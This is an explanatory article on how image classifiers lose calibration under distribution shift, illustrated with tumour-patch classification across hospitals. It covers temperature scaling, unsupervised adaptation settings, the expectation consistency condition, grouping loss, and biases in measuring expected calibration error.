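# Calibration error under distribution shift: the effect of adaptation methods and of the amount of unlabelled target data

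## What are calibration, covariate shift and unsupervised adaptation?

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence in its predictions and how often those predictions are right. It matters most where people act on the confidence as well as the prediction, as they do in medical imaging. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on its own microscope slides to label patches of tissue as tumour or healthy, and checks that predictions with 95% confidence are correct about 95% of the time. A second hospital installs the same network, but it stains tissue a little differently and its scanner has a different colour balance. At this hospital, predictions with 95% confidence are correct only 80% of the time.

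The second hospital has no easy way to notice the extra mistakes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes the usual workflow, in which a physician reviews the images on which the network has low confidence and the confident predictions skip review. Among every 1,000 patches at 95% confidence, the hospital expects 50 mistakes but gets 200. If the cut-off for review is 90%, no pathologist checks these patches.

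The first hospital's images are the source, the distribution that supplied the model's labelled training data. The second hospital's images are the target, the shifted distribution on which the model is used. Target images are usually plentiful, but few have labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that images from real deployment come without labels, which makes performance there difficult or impossible to assess. Unsupervised adaptation uses the unlabelled target images to change the trained model, or only its confidence.

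### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

A network that chooses among K classes ends in K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, one score per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the largest softmax output p_k, and that value is the confidence. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true label. The softmax outputs form a probability distribution, but the formula does not guarantee that they match real frequencies.

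Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. This is called top-label calibration because it tests only the probability of the predicted class. It is a fairly weak standard. For example, a tumour classifier that makes equal numbers of "tumour" and "healthy" predictions, all at 90% confidence, would pass if 80% of the "tumour" predictions and all of the "healthy" ones were correct, because its overall accuracy would be 90%. Stricter versions test each class separately, or the whole list of probabilities at once.

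Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. A predictor that labels each patch "tumour" or "healthy" by tossing a coin, always with 50% confidence, is perfectly calibrated because it is right half the time whatever the mix of patches, but its predictions are useless. A classifier that is right on 95% of patches and always gives 99.9% confidence is very useful, even though it is badly calibrated.

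In real networks, too, higher accuracy can come with worse calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the smaller one. They attribute this partly to the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

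The probability in the definition is taken over a population of images, so calibration depends on both the classifier and the distribution of images. A network that is calibrated at one hospital may not be calibrated at another.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write p_s for the source distribution and p_t for the target, x for an image and y for its label. Covariate shift, in the definition that Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, use, occurs when

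p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x) while p_s(y | x) = p_t(y | x).

Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but any given image is exactly as likely to show a tumour as before. This can happen when a model is used at a clinic with the same scanner but older patients. Castro and colleagues regard this as the benign case, since a predictor that has learned p(y | x) correctly at the source remains correct at the target. This holds only if the training images cover the kinds of image that the target contains, because the predictor is not guaranteed to be correct on other kinds.

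Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. It occurs when disease prevalence differs between training and use, for example when developers train a model on a balanced set of cases and controls and a screening programme then uses it. The effect on confidence can be large. Suppose a patch's appearance is nine times as common among tumour patches as among healthy ones. If half of all patches are tumour, the chance that this one is tumour is 90%. If only 5% are, Bayes' rule gives 32%, but a network that learned the balanced set perfectly would still give 90%.

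Under concept shift, the meaning of the label changes, so experts at the two sites would label the same image differently. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that use slightly different grading scales, or of one centre that employs senior radiologists and another that employs trainees. They see no clear remedy other than reconciling the labels or annotating some images again. *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024) notes that even a single annotator's style can drift over time.

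It is less clear how to classify a change of scanner or stain. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts it as a subcategory of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues give it a separate name, acquisition shift, because it changes the step from anatomy to image. The distinction matters in practice because a new stain can change p(y | x). Suppose dark nuclei indicate tumour at the first hospital, and the second laboratory's stain darkens every nucleus. If the rest of the patch shows which stain was used, an ideal reader can allow for it, and p(y | x) may well stay the same. If nothing in the patch identifies the stain, the same pixels now come from healthy tissue more often, so p(y | x) has changed even though the definition of "tumour" has not.

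Real shifts between hospitals often combine several kinds of change. In a brain-scan example from Castro and colleagues, a model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients is used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different age range. The age difference also changes how common each tumour type is. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin images from clinics in the United States with images from Australia and New Zealand, where the devices, patients, disease rates and season differed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists scanner, prevalence and population changes for both its chest X-ray and retina data. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, is closer to a single kind of shift, because the paper lists only staining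 as a change and the classes are balanced.

Unlabelled target images cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. They can show that the target images differ from the source images, but covariate shift and label shift both cause such a difference, and pure concept shift does not change the distribution of images. Methods that rely on covariate shift therefore assume, without testing it, that p(y | x) is the same in the source and the target.

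### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

confidence = largest entry of softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. If a patch has a tumour logit of 2.94 and a healthy logit of 0, the softmax gives 95% for tumour. With T = 2.12, the gap between the logits shrinks to 1.39 and the confidence falls to 80%, which is what the second hospital needed. A less clear patch, with a gap of 1, moves from 73% to 62%. Dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so both patches keep the label "tumour" and accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only rescaling linear in the logits with this property. However, a single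 temperature cannot lower confidence on some images and raise it on others.

Developers choose the value of T that makes the true labels most probable on labelled images that the network did not train on. This value is easy to find, and it is unique as long as the network gets at least one of those images wrong. If it gets none wrong, which can happen with a small set, the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above as a simple safeguard.

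Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, though simple, cut a deep network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the fit depends on their assumption that the training, validation and test images all came from the same distribution. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature T, the average loss implied by the model's own probabilities equals the average loss on the true labels of the calibration set. If the network makes more mistakes on the target than on the source, a T that satisfies this equality on the source no longer satisfies it on the target. Penso notes that accuracy usually stays higher on the source than on the target even after adaptation, so a temperature fitted on source labels leaves the model overconfident on the target.

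Experiments on digits support this. Dong and colleagues trained a small network on postal digits and photographed house numbers, then tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Its ECE was 27.3% without calibration and 27.7% with a temperature fitted on the source data, a difference well within the variation between runs. With house numbers as the target, the corresponding values were 61.9% and 61.3%. Separately, they calibrated a larger network on the source data with a different method, and its ECE was 1.5% on source digits and 16.2% on MNIST.

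Dong and colleagues also construct cases in which covariate shift leaves calibration error unchanged, so failure is not certain. But a hospital cannot tell from source labels alone whether it is in such a case. There is also little reason to expect one setting to suit both sites, because in the eight image tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, lower calibration error under shift often came with higher error on the original distribution.

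### Who has which data

Methods for the target domain differ in which data they are allowed to use, and comparisons between them mean little without this information. The table lists the four settings that matter here.

| Setting | From the source | From the target | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation with source data | Labelled images | Unlabelled images, available together with the source | The classifier |
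| Source-free adaptation | The trained model, sometimes stored summaries | A set of unlabelled images, open to repeated passes | The classifier |
| Test-time adaptation | The trained model | The stream of images to classify, usually batch by batch | The classifier |
| Recalibration of a frozen model | The trained model, usually with labelled validation images | Unlabelled images | Only the confidence |

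Adaptation with source data is the oldest approach and the most demanding, because one party must hold both hospitals' images at once. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, note that privacy concerns can make this prohibitive for medical data. Source-free adaptation avoids the problem by sending the target hospital the model without the source images. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, also send histograms of the network's internal features on the source images, a small summary whose size does not grow with the number of images.

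In test-time adaptation, the model must make predictions while it adapts. It sees each batch once but keeps what it learned from earlier batches. Liang and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the source-free setting. The same algorithm can often run in either setting. Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) updates a small part of the network to make its predictions on target images more confident. When adapting a model from house numbers to MNIST, it cut the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass over the target images and to 8.2% in ten.

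Source images are still useful when the shift is hard. In the opposite direction, from MNIST to house numbers, the unadapted network was wrong on 71.3% of images. Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%, while a method that trained on source and target images together reached 38.7%. These error rates don't show how confidence changed.

### Changing the classifier or changing its confidence

Unlabelled target images can serve two purposes. The first three settings in the table use them to change the network's parameters or internal statistics, which changes both its predictions and its confidence. This may improve accuracy a great deal, but calibration may improve or worsen because no term in the usual objectives compares confidence with correctness. Penso reports that current adaptation methods tend to improve accuracy but make confidence less reliable.

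Recalibration changes a network's confidence but not its predictions. A network that is right on 80% of the second hospital's patches will still be right on 80%, but if recalibration succeeds, its average confidence will fall to match. Even without higher accuracy, this would help the hospital, because doubtful patches would again fall below the cut-off and reach a pathologist.

Recalibration is difficult without target labels because calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and unlabelled images can only be used to measure confidence. Running the frozen network on 10,000 target patches is enough to compute its average confidence almost exactly. More patches make that figure more precise, but they cannot by themselves be used to identify the network's mistakes. Every recalibration method that lacks target labels must therefore infer target accuracy from other information, usually labelled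 source images and an assumption about how the source and target distributions relate.

A hospital can also adapt the classifier and then recalibrate it, which is the case Penso studies. Recalibration should come second because a temperature chosen before adaptation was fitted to a network that is no longer in use.

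## How can a classifier stay accurate under covariate shift and lose its calibration?

Calibration compares a network's confidence with its average accuracy over all the images that get that confidence, and some of those images may be harder than others. Among patches with 95% confidence, a network may classify some kinds of tissue perfectly and others correctly only 80% of the time. The average accuracy is then 95% only if three quarters of the patches are of the easier kinds. If the second hospital has a different mix, the average changes, even though the network is the same and each kind of tissue is as hard to classify as before.

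### A worked example

Suppose a tissue classifier assigns 95% confidence to half of the patches and 85% to the other half. Each half contains clear patches, which the classifier always gets right, and difficult ones, which it sometimes gets wrong.

| Confidence | Kind of patch | Chance of a correct prediction | Share at this confidence, source | Share at this confidence, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
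| 95% | Clear | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 95% | Difficult | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| 85% | Clear | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 85% | Difficult | 70% | 50% | 33% |

At the first hospital, accuracy matches confidence in both halves:

0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95

0.50 × 1.0 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.85

At the second hospital, both halves are correct 90% of the time:

0.50 × 1.0 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.90

0.67 × 1.0 + 0.33 × 0.7 = 0.90

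Overall accuracy is 90% at both hospitals. Average confidence is also 90% at both, since half of the patches still get 95% and half get 85%. But ECE has risen from 0 to 5 percentage points:

0.5 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.85| = 0.05

The network is overconfident on half of the patches and underconfident on the other half, and the two errors cancel in the overall averages. A hospital would not detect the problem by comparing its overall accuracy with its average confidence, or by tracking only the distribution of confidence values. If it sent only patches with confidence below 90% to human review, 500 of every 1,000 would skip review, and the hospital would expect 25 mistakes among them but get 50.

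Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because one half needs lower confidence and the other needs higher. In a two-class problem, the best single temperature is about 0.79, which still leaves an ECE of 3.8 points. That temperature also makes the network more confident on every patch, including those where it was already overconfident.

### The expectation consistency condition

Dong and colleagues derive the exact condition under which calibration carries over from source to target. For top-label calibration, write c for the confidence and P(correct | x) for the chance that the prediction on image x is right. They show that

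P_s(correct | c) = P_t(correct | c)

holds exactly when the average of P(correct | x) over source images with confidence c equals its average over target images with confidence c. They call this the expectation consistency condition. In their main version, c is the whole list of class probabilities, and the averages that must match are those of the true posterior, the probability of each class given the image.

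The proof takes one line of probability theory:

P(correct | c) = ∫ P(correct | x) p(x | c) dx

A frozen network predicts the same class for a given image at both hospitals, and under covariate shift the probabilities of the image's true label are also the same, so P(correct | x) does not change. Only p(x | c), the mix of images with confidence c, can differ between the hospitals.

The importance weight w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x), which measures how much more common an image is at the target than at the source, helps to show which changes of mix do damage. If the target contains only images that the source could also have produced, the condition can be rearranged as

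target accuracy at c − source accuracy at c = Cov_s(w, P(correct | x) | c) / E_s(w | c)

The numerator is a covariance among source images with confidence c. It is zero unless the images that become more common are, on the whole, easier or harder than other images with the same confidence. In the worked example, difficult patches became twice as common among patches with 95% confidence, which lowered accuracy in that group by 5 points.

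Dong and colleagues give a simple case in which a shift does not worsen calibration. The input x is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on −0.5 at the source and +0.5 at the target. Between −2 and 2, the model gives class 1 the probability 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. The model therefore gives a score of 0.75 at both x = −1 and x = 1. About 73% of the inputs with this score are near −1 at the source and near 1 at the target. The true probability is 0.5 at both points, so this change does not affect calibration at that score. The same holds at every other score because the model's probability and the true probability are both symmetric around zero.

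In this example, the model assigns a confidence of 0.75 when the correct value is 0.5, and the shift preserves that error. The condition ensures only that calibration at each confidence level is the same on the target as on the source. ECE can still rise if the target has more predictions at the levels with the largest errors. A model that is perfectly calibrated on the source stays perfectly calibrated on the target if the condition holds at every confidence level that occurs there.

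The two hospitals' images therefore do not have to look alike. Full alignment, p_s(x) = p_t(x), would preserve calibration, but the condition requires only that the average of P(correct | x) match at each confidence level. The second hospital's slides could keep their different colours as long as patches with 95% confidence, for example, were correct equally often at both hospitals. Nobody can observe the target average without target labels, so Dong and colleagues estimate P(correct | x) from source labels and build a training loss on the condition.

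In practice, large shifts usually violate the condition. Dong and colleagues calibrated a network on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Its ECE was 3.8% on those images and 22.3% on photographs of the same classes. Another network had an ECE of 1.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 55.8% on sketches of those classes. We can't tell from these results how much of the calibration failure came from a change of mix.

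### Do images with the same confidence really differ?

A change of mix can only harm calibration if images with the same confidence differ in their chance of being classified correctly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the loss due to such differences the grouping loss. They give the example of a cancer-risk model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The model is calibrated for this group, but the group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. In a clinic where three quarters of these patients came from the second subgroup, 40% would have cancer.

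Under squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same score. It can be positive even when calibration error is zero. At the first hospital in the worked example, ECE is zero, but the chance of a correct prediction has a variance of 0.0075 at 95% confidence and 0.0225 at 85%. If the variance were zero at every confidence level, no reweighting of the source images could make the classifier miscalibrated.

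Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss of 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. They sorted predictions into confidence bins, used a decision tree to divide each bin into regions according to the network's internal features, and compared accuracy between the regions on held-out images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most of the networks had a substantial grouping loss. Even after recalibration had matched its confidence to its accuracy on average, one network was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Visual inspection suggested that the regions differed in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition. A network recalibrated on ImageNet-R could therefore have a different calibration error on a collection with more tattoos and fewer toys.

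On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss. Their method gives only a lower bound, so it could have missed some. But if the source images at each confidence level are about equally difficult, a new mix of the same images cannot harm calibration much, and the large errors on sketches and paintings must come mainly from images unlike any in the training set.

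In medicine, a model can still rank patients well when its predicted probabilities no longer match observed outcomes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its ability to rank patients by risk did not systematically decline. Over the same period, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. This was not pure covariate shift, because better anaesthesia and surgical care gave the same patient a lower risk in 2011 than in 2001.

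In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) studied a change that was closer to covariate shift. They trained a tumour classifier on Camelyon17 slides from three hospitals and set its decision threshold so that it recognised tumour and healthy patches equally well. At two new hospitals, the old threshold no longer gave this balance, because the scores had shifted. Matching the distribution of scores to that of the original hospitals restored most of the balance, but accuracy was about 93% both before and after matching. They did not report ECE, but their results show that a change of stain can shift a network's scores in a way that overall accuracy does not reveal.

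### Images unlike the training data

In the worked example, every kind of patch at the second hospital also occurred at the first, so the labelled source patches could be used to correct the confidence if one knew how to weight them. A new stain, however, can produce patches that the first hospital never had. The importance weight for these patches is enormous or infinite, and no weighting of source patches can replace them. Even if p(y | x) is the same at both hospitals, the network has to extrapolate to estimate it for these patches.

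The last layer of a network shows how extrapolation can change confidence but not accuracy. This layer computes the logits as weighted sums of internal features, plus constants. Ignoring the constants, a new stain that doubled every feature would also double the gap between the logits. For a patch with a gap of 2.94, confidence in "tumour" would rise from 95% to 99.7%. If the stain halved every feature instead, confidence would fall to 81%. The network would label the patch "tumour" in all three cases.

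Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, looked for such changes inside a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran the network on test images altered by 19 types of corruption, each at five intensities, and recorded the outputs of its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal features using means and variances stored from training. On corrupted images, these outputs often fell outside their range on the training images, so later layers received kinds of input that had not occurred in training.

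They then measured, for each corruption, how far the distribution of activations near the end of the network had moved from the training distribution. The farther it had moved, the worse the Brier score tended to be. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so it increases when either calibration or accuracy gets worse. Accuracy also fell with distance, so the trend does not by itself show how much of the damage was to calibration. The correlation also does not prove that the shifted activations caused the worse scores, since a stronger corruption also destroys information in the image. Replacing the stored means and variances with those of the corrupted batch brought the activations back towards their training range and generally improved the Brier score, which is somewhat better evidence that the shift in activations was a cause.

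Unfamiliar inputs can make a network less confident rather than overconfident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets, with shifts such as noise, sketches and new subtypes of a class. As the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the predictions usually moved towards a constant. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is close to the class frequencies in the training set, so confidence is low when the classes are balanced. In networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, they traced this to features that shrank from layer to layer until the network's constants dominated the output. The features shrank because, for unfamiliar images, they lay partly in directions to which the weight matrices barely responded.

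Lower confidence does not guarantee good calibration, because accuracy can fall by more or less than confidence does. If confidence drops from 95% to 85% while accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, the network is overconfident by 15 points. If accuracy stays at 95%, the same drop in confidence leaves it underconfident by 10 points. Kang and colleagues also found that the tendency towards lower confidence did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when it can be relied on.

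### How much calibration suffers in practice

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large measurement of calibration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, which gave 80 shifted versions of each set. They compared an ordinary network with several methods for improving its confidence estimates, including temperature scaling with labelled source images; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages many predictions; and ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten networks with different random starting points. The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

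| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruptions, but ECE rose steeply as the corruptions became stronger. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median ECE slightly, from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on the source does not usually carry over to shifted data. They also tested networks trained on MNIST digits on images of letters. Most methods produced confident predictions, which is another exception to the drift that Kang and colleagues describe.

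The advantage of ensembles is consistent with extrapolation being part of the problem. Networks trained from different starting points tend to agree where the training data constrained them and disagree elsewhere, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence where they disagree. Model size did not explain the advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better on moderate and strong corruptions. Accuracy fell along with calibration in these experiments, so they provide less evidence about cases in which accuracy holds.

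*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image models on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. Calibration again got worse as corruption increased, but more slowly in two newer designs that do not use convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Larger models were better calibrated under shift, although they were slightly worse on the source. The designs with the best calibration on the source were also among the best under shift. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion of Ovadia and colleagues, because they compared methods of improving one network's confidence rather than different networks.

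*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an even larger departure from the trend. Three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy but an ECE of 9.4%. On ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected in much the same way as the first, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for three older ones. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which worsened the older networks' calibration but offset some of the newer networks' original underconfidence.

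A lower ECE on the target may therefore come from two errors partly cancelling rather than from robustness, and correcting one error can expose the other. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling on source images removed the underconfidence on those images, but it made ECE on strongly corrupted images 1.8 to 3.4 points higher than without correction.

Most of these results concern artificial corruptions or photographs from the web. Roschewitz and colleagues studied eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including changes of scanner and stain, and again found that ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. Networks that started from large pretrained models were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch, though not because of their size. Adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for recalibration improved the calibration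 of single networks but often made that of ensembles worse on shifted images.

### When adaptation itself raises confidence

A change of mix or extrapolation can damage the calibration of an unaltered network, and adapting the network can damage it too. Entropy minimisation, which Tent uses, makes predictions on target images more confident whether or not they are right, so it can raise confidence without raising accuracy. Methods that only realign internal features do not minimise entropy, but they could still harm calibration. Nado and colleagues point out that realignment could move the activations of unfamiliar images into regions where the network is highly confident, although in their experiments it seemed to move them into regions where the network was uncertain.

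## How is expected calibration error measured, and when does it mislead?

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so measuring it requires labels. Benchmarks of unsupervised adaptation have target labels but withhold them from the adaptation method and use them only to score the result. A single prediction is either right or wrong, and hardly any two images get exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions with similar confidence into bins. For n predictions in M bins, Guo and colleagues give the formula

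ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their mean confidence.

Suppose a hospital has labels for 1,000 patches and uses ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide. With two classes, confidence never falls below 50%, so five bins stay empty.

| Confidence | Patches | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, points | Share × gap |
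|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 65% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 75% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 86% | 8 | 1.60 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 97% | 7 | 4.20 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 6.8 points. The top bin contributes 4.2 of these points because it holds 60% of the patches, even though its gap is not the largest. Overall accuracy is 82.6% and mean confidence is 88.9%.

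### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the network is calibrated, the bars end on the diagonal. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and one that ends above it indicates underconfidence. For the patches in the table, the leftmost bar would end above the diagonal, at 60% accuracy for 55% confidence, and the other four would end below it.

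ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show these shares, so they print a histogram of confidence above each diagram. Without the histogram, the bar for 50 patches looks as important as the bar for 600.

They also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 8 points in the table. This measure suits high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average, but a single prediction can inflate it. If a bin contains only one prediction, made with 75% confidence, and it is wrong, the maximum calibration error is at least 75 points.

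### Mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE

Papers on adaptation often publish accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. A simple inequality recovers some of the missing information. The overall difference between confidence and accuracy is the weighted sum of the differences in the bins:

mean confidence − accuracy = Σ_m (n_m / n) × (conf_m − acc_m)

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

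|mean confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE.

The two sides are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. In the table they differ slightly, at 6.3 and 6.8 points, because one bin is underconfident while the rest are overconfident. In general, let O be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins and U the part from underconfident ones. Then ECE = O + U, while mean confidence minus accuracy is O − U, and therefore

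mean confidence = accuracy + ECE − 2U.

Mean confidence therefore cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, whatever bins are used. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove that calibration error without bins splits into the same two parts, overconfidence and underconfidence, and they estimate each separately. The split matters to a hospital because overconfidence lets mistakes go unreviewed, while underconfidence sends pathologists patches they did not need to see.

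If a network's confidence is near 100% on every image, no bin can be more than slightly underconfident, and ECE is close to the error rate. Eastwood and colleagues report a case like this for images of characters in 47 classes. They adapted a network by training it on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions treated as true labels. On the most severe corruption, accuracy was 2.7% and ECE was 97.2%. Mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE minus 2U, where U is the part of ECE that comes from underconfident bins. Since U must lie between zero and the accuracy, mean confidence was between 94.5% and 99.9%, even though the network was wrong about nearly every image.

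For a network like this, ECE gives almost no information beyond accuracy. If further adaptation raised accuracy by 10 points and left confidence near 100%, ECE would fall by 10 points, but the confidence would be no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

### Which bins, and how many?

The bins in the table have equal width. The main alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) say in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that 15 equal-width bins are the most popular choice. Penso uses 15 bins for both ECE and its equal-mass version, usually called adaptive ECE. Nado and colleagues use 10 bins for corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 30 for corrupted ImageNet images.

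These choices affect the result. If the hospital merged its two lowest bins, the new bin would hold 100 patches with 60% accuracy and 60% mean confidence, so its gap would be zero. ECE would fall from 6.8 to 6.3 points with no change in the network. With enough data, merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, construct an extreme case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 49 points. In a more ordinary test, they recalibrated an ImageNet network and measured its error on 25,000 images. Using 15 bins, they found an error of about 2 points, but with finer bins it was at least twice as high. (They used a root-mean-square version of calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.)

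Equal-mass bins help when confidence is unevenly spread. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are so confident that equal-width binning puts most predictions in the top bin, where it treats 91% and 99.9% alike. Equal-mass binning divides this range more finely and avoids nearly empty bins elsewhere. Roelofs and colleagues simulated predictions with the same statistics as those of ten real networks, so they knew the true calibration error, again in root-mean-square form. For each of the three binned estimators they tested, equal-mass bins gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width bins did.

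More bins are not always better, because each bin then holds fewer predictions and its accuracy becomes less certain. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, analyse this trade-off for a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its equal-mass bin. Under mild smoothness assumptions, they show that the squared error of the new probabilities is at most of the order of

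B/n + 1/B²

for B bins and n labelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The term B/n comes from sampling error within the bins, and 1/B² comes from giving different predictions the same probability. The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so eight times as many labels justify only twice as many bins. The theory does not fix the constant, so it cannot settle whether 10 or 15 is right for a given test set. It also concerns recalibration rather than measurement, although other researchers have proposed the same cube-root rule for measuring calibration error.

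### Small samples make ECE too high

Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds ten predictions, all with 90% confidence. The gap between accuracy and confidence is zero only if exactly nine are correct, which has a 39% chance. There is a 35% chance that all ten are correct and a 19% chance that eight are, and the gap is 10 points in both cases. Because ECE uses absolute values, bins with too many correct predictions do not cancel bins with too few. The expected gap is therefore 7 points, even though the true gap is zero.

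For larger bins, if the true accuracy p equals the confidence, the expected gap is approximately

√(2p(1 − p) / (π n_m)).

Halving it takes four times as many labels. The table compares the calibrated network with an overconfident one with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy.

| Predictions in the bin | Expected gap, true gap 0 | Expected gap, true gap 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 points | 8.5 points |
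| 100 | 2.4 points | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 5.0 points |

The bias is larger for the calibrated network, and Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Small test sets therefore make good and bad methods look more alike than they are. With ten predictions per bin, the expected measured difference is only 1.5 points when the real difference is 5.

This bias can create a false trend in studies of how much target data adaptation needs. For example, a hospital might adapt a network on 100 target patches and measure ECE on the same patches, then repeat the process with 10,000. If it uses ten equally full bins and the network is perfectly calibrated both times, with confidence close to 90% on every patch, measured ECE would fall from about 7 points to 0.8. On a graph, this would look like better calibration from more unlabelled data, although the fall would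 come entirely from the more accurate measurement.

The remedy is to use the same labelled evaluation set for every adaptation size. If this is impossible, the evaluator can score random subsets of equal size. The evaluator can also simulate a perfectly calibrated network by marking each prediction as correct with a probability equal to its confidence, then computing ECE from these artificial outcomes. The average over many repetitions shows how large an ECE to expect from such a network on a set of that size.

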